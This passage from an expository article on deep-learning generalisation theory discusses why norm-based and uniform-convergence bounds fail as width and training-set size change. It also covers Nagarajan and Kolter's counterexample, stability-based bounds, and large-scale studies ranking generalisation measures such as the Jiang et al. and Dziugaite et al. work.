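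The VC bound, by contrast, grows with width but falls as 1/√n, because the number of weights doesn't depend on the data. Replacing the weight count with norms therefore improved the bound's trend with width but worsened its trend with n.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to improve the bounds. Choosing a larger γ did not help much. With γ set to the median margin, half the training points count at least partly as errors, and the second term still grew as n^0.48. Training with the squared loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance from the starting weights, gave norms that grew at least as fast as n^0.3. Moving the reference point did not work either, because no single point can be close to all the networks that training might produce. Two networks that start from the same weights and train on different samples end up far apart, and the distance between them grows with n. The same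 happens when they train on the same data in a different order.

With 16,384 images, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. The 2018 width comparison used a batch size of 64, so its norms probably depended less on n than those in most rows of the table.

The bounds also grow with training-set size on data other than MNIST. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, published a small example in which a network with 1,000 hidden units learns to separate two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions. As the training set grows from 256 to 16,384 points, test error falls and all three bounds rise.

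### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

In the second part of the paper, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classifier for which a better choice of norm could not solve the problem.

The first few coordinates of each input contain the signal, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other M coordinates contain normally distributed noise with variance 32/M, so the squared length of the noise is about 32 for any M. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent adds each training input times its label to them.

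Suppose n = 1,000 and M is 16 million. The score times the label then depends on the kind of point:

1. **A new point.** The signal contributes 4. The noise in the weights comes from other points, so it adds only a random number of typical size 32√(n/M) ≈ 0.25. The classifier is almost never wrong.
2. **A training point.** The weights contain this point's own noise, which adds another 32. The total is about 36.
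3. **A training point with its noise reversed.** The signal and the label stay the same, but the noise now contributes −32. The total is about −28, so the classifier is wrong.

The classifier therefore has almost no test error but misclassifies every point in the reversed training set. Normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is as likely to be drawn as the original.

Uniform convergence fails here because it requires training and test error to be close for every function in the class on the same data set. The bound may fail on a share δ of data sets, but these must be the same for every function. For δ below 1/4, the data sets where the bound must hold include some data set and its reversed copy, and the class includes the classifier trained on the original. That classifier has a test error of at most ε but an error of 1 on the reversed copy. A two-sided bound, which limits the difference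 between training and test error in both directions, must therefore be at least 1 − ε.

The result holds even for the smallest class that could give a guarantee, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on the remaining data sets. A better norm would not help, because it could only describe a smaller class. The norm-based linear bound from the first section, Br/√n, does no better. The weight vector has length about 6√n, so this bound is about 34 for every n, or 0.94 after dividing by a margin of 36.

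M corresponds to width in this example. Increasing M shrinks the random contribution in step 1 and so lowers the test error, but the two-sided bound cannot fall below 1 − ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a data set as likely as the original. Test error fell as n^(−0.5) with training-set size n, but the network misclassified every moved point, even when n was about 65,000. The decision boundary usually lies between the spheres, but near a training point it bulges past the other sphere.

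They conjecture that ordinary deep networks also have a simple overall boundary with many small fluctuations that depend on the training set. The evidence for this is limited. When the outer radius was 2, the network classified both the test data and the moved points perfectly, so the argument no longer applied.

### Replies to the theorem

The theorem covers particular data distributions and unregularised training. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They consider this a side issue because networks generalise well without such regularisation. But most networks in practical use have some regularisation, so the exception is significant.

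Another way around the problem would be a one-sided bound. In the example, the error on the reversed data is higher than the test error, which is harmless because a guarantee only has to rule out a test error much higher than the error on the data. But the standard proof methods bound the difference in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided, so Nagarajan and Kolter checked the two usual ways of converting them into bounds for an ordinary network without noise. When ε is tiny, one of the resulting bounds is still at least about 0.22 in the linear example and the other is close to 1.

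Their result does not rule out good bounds for a modified network. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a small bound. In this example, no uniform convergence proof can extend that bound to the original classifier. They suggest that bounds for compressed or randomised networks may work because compression and noise remove the fluctuations.

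Andrew Gordon Wilson defended the older tools in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds already account for the good generalisation of overparameterised models. A countable-hypothesis bound works like the compression bounds in the last section. If each function has a probability P that is fixed before training, the gap is at most

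√((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Functions with short descriptions can have a large P, and so a small bound, at any width.

This does not get around the linear example. The inequality behind the formula is symmetric, so after replacing δ by δ/2 it limits the difference in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also covers bounds that give each function its own value. The bound must be nearly vacuous in the linear example because the noise weights need a very long description. Wilson's position is therefore strongest if real networks are much easier to compress than this classifier. Some are, according to non-vacuous compression bounds, but those bounds apply to the compressed versions of the networks.

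### Bounds that follow the training algorithm

Nagarajan and Kolter recommend exploring algorithmic stability, a different approach based on how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. If the loss on any point changes by at most β, the expected generalisation gap is at most β. The proof does not involve functions that training would not produce, or data sets chosen to suit a particular function.

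In the linear example, leaving out one training point lowers that point's score from about 36 to about 4, so the classifier still gets it right. Because the left-out point is like any new point, this is direct evidence of a small test error.

Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2015 that SGD is stable when the loss is convex and smooth. Their β is 2G² times the sum of the learning rates, divided by n, where G is the largest possible gradient. This formula doesn't include the width or a norm of the weights. But neural networks have non-convex losses, and the version for those losses needs learning rates that shrink in proportion to 1/t after t steps. G can also depend on the width, so β may again depend on the width implicitly.

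Other proofs follow the weights of very wide networks during training. Their bounds do not depend on width, but Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the proofs require restrictive training settings. A 2018 result by Li and Liang needs a learning rate of about n^(−1.2) and batches of at least about √n examples. Another 2018 result, by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, needs a learning rate inversely proportional to the width, and its bound falls only as n^(−0.16). Ten times the data would lower that bound by 31%, whereas it lowers the test error of the five-layer networks by 63%. Because the learning rate must change with the width, the bound also cannot describe what happens when only the width changes.

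### Ranking thousands of networks

Testing one bound in one setting at a time can be misleading, because the setting may happen to suit the bound. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Some measures came from experiments and others from theorems, though many of the latter are only the main term of a bound, without its constants.

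*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* varies width, depth, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser, with three values for each. The widths are 192, 384 and 768 channels. This gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations for CIFAR-10. All the networks used batch normalisation, and training stopped at a cross-entropy of about 0.01.

The score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average over all pairs. Suppose three networks of increasing width have gaps of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17, and a bound has the values 30, 40 and 35. The bound puts both pairs that include the first network in the wrong order and the remaining pair in the right order, so τ = (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3.

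A high τ over all the networks can be misleading. A measure that perfectly reflected depth but was otherwise random would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting and averaged over the groups. The table gives the averages for width.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.171 | −0.048 |
| Spectral-norm bound, zero references | −0.240 | −0.110 |
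| Product of Frobenius norms / margin | −0.088 | 0.009 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.166 | −0.030 |
| Path norm | 0.178 | 0.061 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, random weight noise | −0.086 | 0.066 |
| Sharpness bound, worst-case weight change | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| Inverse of the tolerated relative weight change, worst case | 0.269 | 0.268 |

The number of weights, in the first row, always rises with width, so its score of −0.171 means that the wider network had the smaller gap in about 59% of pairs. On SVHN it was about 52%. Width had only a weak effect on the gap in these networks, so no measure could score well without predicting very small differences. Jiang and colleagues showed this by adding random errors of about 0.02 to the true gaps and ranking the networks by the result, which scored only 0.32 to 0.36 for width on CIFAR-10.

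Within those limits, the spectral-norm bound does worse than counting weights, ranking about 38% of pairs correctly. Distance from initialisation scores almost the same as the number of weights, as it would if wider networks nearly always moved farther. Such a trend would conflict with the earlier experiments on fully connected networks, where the distance stayed level or fell as width grew. The networks here were convolutional, and many used dropout or adaptive optimisers, so the earlier finding may not extend to them.

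The PAC-Bayes results suggest that the norms lower the scores. Removing the norm of the weights and using only the inverse of the tolerated noise raises the score on CIFAR-10 from −0.086 to 0.056, and the same change raises the score of the worst-case version from 0.185 to 0.263. The best measure in the table also sets each weight's allowed change in proportion to its size. It is the inverse of the largest such change that keeps the training error at or below 10%.

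Across all seven settings, the same measure had the best average score, 0.516. The spectral-norm bound averaged −0.434, and it was wrong about depth almost every time. The path norm did fairly well overall, with 0.311. The variance of the gradients at the end of training scored 0.292 and was positive for every setting, including 0.230 for width. (The paper prints the inverse margin with opposite signs in two tables, so its direction is unclear.)

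### Averages and worst cases

A measure can do well on average and still always fail in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should be judged by its worst case. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as width, and trained ten networks for each setting. The sign-error is the share of the resulting 100 comparisons in which a measure predicts the wrong direction, with more weight on large differences. They tested 24 measures this way on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using about 1.6 million comparisons.

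Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. For changes in width, all of them had a worst-case sign-error close to 1.

The width results rest on little data, however. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs whose difference in test error was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs, which left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width (8.2%). The networks in the discarded pairs were so overparameterised that changing the width made almost no difference to test error. A ranking test cannot use these pairs, so a measure that correctly stayed constant across them would not score any higher. But they are good evidence against a bound that grows tenfold from one network in a pair to the other.

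Most measures correctly predicted that more data reduces the gap. The exceptions included products of Frobenius norms, which sometimes grew with n in shallow networks with as few as 8 units per layer. This failure is milder than the one in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, which used much smaller batches.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a measure can predict test error well without causing it. A support vector machine chooses the separating boundary with the largest margin. If it generalises equally well as the number of input features grows, the VC dimension cannot explain that, but a bound based on the margin can. This bound uses the length of the weight vector. Doubling the weights after training doubles the bound but leaves every classification unchanged, so the length cannot itself cause the good test error. It reflects how the data and the training rule interact, and the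 prediction may fail when either changes.

The 2025 paper *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, using networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

### Limits on bounds that know the algorithm

Gastpar and colleagues partly explain these failures. Their theorem, described with the VC bound, limits estimates that ignore the training algorithm. A bound that takes the algorithm into account can use more information. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate of the test error.

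They proved a trade-off for algorithms that learn. In one version, each input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to 10, and each labelling takes a weighted sum of these numbers and gives the remainder after division by 11. Any two different labellings disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. The algorithm sees fewer than d examples and returns a labelling from a particular preferred family whenever one fits them.

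The algorithm's preference for labellings in the family lets it learn, but also makes it hard to verify that it has learned. If the true labelling is in the family, the algorithm can find it and make no errors. If the true labelling is outside the family, a member may still fit the examples by chance, but will be wrong on 10/11 of inputs. The training data often look the same in both cases. Any estimate of the test error is therefore within 0.45 of the true value with probability at most about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss between the two possible values.

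Remainders are very unlike photographs, and Gastpar and colleagues accept that the setting may seem artificial. But networks can represent such functions, and some specially designed networks provably learn the two-label version with SGD. For other cases, they suggest that every proposed bound should come with either a statement of the data distributions it is meant for or assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off. Few of the bounds that researchers have compared across widths come with either.
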